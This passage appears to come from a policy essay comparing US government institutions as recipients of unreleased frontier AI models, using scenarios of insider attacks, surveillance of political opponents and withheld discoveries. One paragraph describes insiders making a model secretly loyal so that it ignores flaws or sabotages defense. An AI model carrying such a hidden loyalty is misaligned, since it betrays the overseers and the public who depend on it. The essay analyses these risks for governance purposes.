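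The Department of Defense also has far more money than DOE. It sought $961.6 billion for 2026, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). The total is about 20 times DOE's whole budget, and the $33.7 billion is about four times the budget of DOE's Office of Science. With that money, the department could buy enough computing power to run a model at closer to a company's scale.

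The Defense Department's spending hasn't yet given its staff good tools. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription replaced four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect its models to an inbox. The time saved is one person's estimate, and the trouble building agents fits poorly with the department's claim in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. Perhaps ordinary users can make only simple ones. Either way, an institution can buy access for millions of people and still be much less capable than a company whose engineers build AI into all their work.

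The Defense Department's strongest advantage is that it can act on what it learns. If a model found a flaw in a military network, the department could order its own staff to repair it that day. If a foreign government stole the model, US forces could attack the computers that ran it.

The military's power to respond is less useful against a company in California than against a target abroad, and most of the insiders who worry supporters of a counterweight are in the United States. Federal law bars the armed forces from most domestic policing, although the president can make exceptions in an insurrection. The NSA generally needs a court order to target an American's communications. The FBI would normally investigate a hostile insider, and CISA would help civilian agencies protect themselves.

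In his strategy, Hegseth also tells his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model reliably does what people intend. One of the strategy's lead projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A commander in a war may have to take such risks, but they are much harder to justify with an unreleased model that its own developers may be unable to control. DOE hasn't proved to be a careful host either, but its scientists can usually wait another month for an answer.

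### Giving the model to several recipients

In their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several independent recipients. Michael made a similar argument about suppliers when he told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one company's model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes so often. Depending on one recipient has the same weakness, since that recipient may be incompetent, compromised or under pressure.

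Suppose Argonne, the NSA and CAISI all received a model on the same day and ran the same tests. If the company had quietly given one of them a weaker version, that institution's scores would differ from the others'. If the NSA declared the model too dangerous to release, scientists at Argonne could check part of the evidence. If an official told CAISI to bury a bad result, the other two would still have it.

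Having several recipients only works if they may talk to each other and to Congress, and secrecy rules could easily prevent that. An NSA analyst might be unable to tell a scientist at Argonne why a test result was alarming, and the scientist might not know that the NSA had tested the model at all. A rule that creates several recipients would therefore need to include a shared set of unclassified tests and a duty to report disagreements.

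Not every recipient needs the weights, and giving them to more institutions would give thieves more targets. One well-protected site could run the model while the other institutions sent it questions and kept their own records of the answers. But whoever controlled the site could cut off the others.

The harder problem is that Argonne, the NSA and CAISI all answer to the president. They could check a company and might catch each other's mistakes, but a single presidential order could silence them all. A recipient independent of the president would have to be outside the executive branch. Anthropic and GSA, the government's purchasing agency, set a small precedent in August 2025 when they agreed to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as to civilian agencies. But GSA is part of the executive branch and obeyed the president's ban at once. Congress would need its own contract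 with the developer, perhaps through its auditors at GAO.

### How the hosts compare

The ratings below are judgments based on each institution's legal powers and record, and none of the people quoted here proposed them. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense but has its own row because its skills and powers differ so much from the rest of the department's.

| Host | Coercive power | Expertise | Openness | Ability to respond |
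|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | Low by itself, but it designs nuclear weapons and works for the military | Very high in weapons physics and large computers | Low | Medium: can test a model against secret information and advise other agencies |
| Science laboratory | Very low | High across the sciences, lower in hacking | High for open research | Low: can warn, publish and help repair software |
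| Department of Defense | Very high | High in military operations, but it depends on companies for AI | Low | Very high abroad, restricted at home |
| NSA | High, through surveillance and hacking | Very high in codes and network security | Very low | High on classified networks, restricted against Americans |
| CAISI | Very low | High in testing models, with a small staff | Medium on paper; officials reportedly told it to stop publishing | Low: can warn developers and other agencies |

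The hosts best able to respond to an attack could also do the most harm with the model. CAISI and the science laboratories have similar strengths, but CAISI only tests models, while Argonne's scientists would use one every day and could run it on their own large computers.

### A company insider turns on the government

Imagine that a few people at an AI company use an internal-only model to find unknown flaws in government software. They break into several agencies, read officials' messages and threaten to shut down payment systems unless the government drops an investigation.

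The NSA would be the most useful of the five hosts. It could have used the same model to search classified networks for the same flaws before the attack, and it already uses Mythos to test the defenses of military networks. During the attack, its staff could work out how the intruders got in and help other agencies shut them out. The rest of the Department of Defense would benefit from this but could add little, because the attackers are Americans on American soil and the FBI would be responsible for arresting them.

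The NSA's weak point is its relationship with the developer. If the agency needs the developer's engineers to make full use of a model, then during an attack by the developer's insiders it would be relying on the attackers' colleagues. There is no reason to suspect the engineers who went to the NSA in 2026, but a government that wants protection from a developer's insiders has to be able to run the model without that developer's help.

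The laboratories could help defend against attackers who use AI models. Administrators at Los Alamos already run o3 on an isolated machine and could train others to do the same. Argonne could search for flaws in open-source software, which civilian agencies and companies also use, and send fixes to its maintainers. But neither laboratory would help much if its model were two generations behind the attackers', because it would miss many of the flaws they found.

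Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe the danger that insiders might have made the model secretly loyal to themselves. The NSA's copy could then ignore certain flaws or sabotage the defense, and every other host's copy would do the same. Finding such a loyalty takes patient research by people with deep access to the model. CAISI and the laboratories are better placed to do this than an agency in the middle of an emergency, so they should ideally examine a model before the NSA depends on it.

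### An official turns the model on opponents

Suppose a senior official wants to weaken the opposition before an election. The official asks a small team to use phone location records the government has bought to identify the people who organize and fund protests, and to look for ways to embarrass or prosecute them.

Giving the model to the Department of Defense or the NSA would make this worse. Both have data, trained analysts and classified networks that would hide the work. Under an "any lawful use" term, the developer would have no right to object unless the project broke the law, and it probably wouldn't know about the project. Government lawyers would decide in secret whether the project was lawful, and a court might never hear the case.

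Argonne would be of little use to the official because it doesn't hold the records, and its staff include many university researchers and foreign scientists who would notice a strange new project. A weapons laboratory would be easier to misuse because its classified network could hide the team's prompts from most colleagues, and its staff are used to working for intelligence agencies.

A science laboratory could also help prevent such a scheme. Its researchers could test how well the model identifies individuals from synthetic location records, then publish the results. That would give Congress evidence for a law against buying real records. But Argonne couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing, and a president could order the laboratory's managers to drop the research.

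None of the five hosts would reliably stop the official. Congress, the courts, inspectors general, employees who refuse to take part and the developer would all matter more. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans covered much of what this official wants to do, and the government punished the company for defending it. In this case the company provides protection against a danger from within the government, which is the reverse of the argument for a government counterweight. A law that forced developers to hand over every model with no limits on its use would remove one of the few obstacles to the official.

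### A company keeps a discovery to itself

A company might also withhold a scientific advance. Suppose its internal model designs a much better battery, and the company keeps the design secret while it buys lithium mines. No one is in immediate danger, but the company gains wealth and influence that it would have to share if others understood the technology.

A science laboratory is the best host here. Chemists at Argonne, which has a large battery program, could give the same model the same kind of problem, make the most promising materials and publish what worked, if their license allowed it. They might fail if the company had used private data or far more computing power. A weapons laboratory could do some of this work, but the NSA has little reason to design batteries, and CAISI has no laboratory to make them in.

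The real example from December 2026 is harder, because secrecy probably protected people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the two companies announced their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they would not publish their methods. VandeHei writes that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared China might steal it. He wasn't sure all of them had complied, but a day later Constantin, in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused.

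The NSA is considering permanent rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses with AI, and give the NSA a first look at any findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The headline of Constantin's second article quotes the objection that there is "No way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mathematicians elsewhere now know there is something to find, and they may find it with other models.

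No host knows more about codes than the NSA, but the agency has a conflict of interest because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. It benefits from knowing about a weakness that its targets don't know about. According to press reports from 2017, it had used the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack for years before telling Microsoft. In December 2026, by contrast, it urged people to upgrade their encryption. But if only the companies and the NSA know the details of a weakness, outsiders can't tell whether the official advice covers everything at risk.

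A weapons laboratory such as Sandia or Los Alamos would be a useful second reviewer. Its mathematicians with clearances could check how serious an encryption weakness was without publishing it, and they have less to gain than the NSA from leaving it unfixed. NIST could then tell the public which systems to replace and by what date. An open laboratory such as Argonne should get the details later, once most people have switched to safer encryption and publication would do more good than harm.
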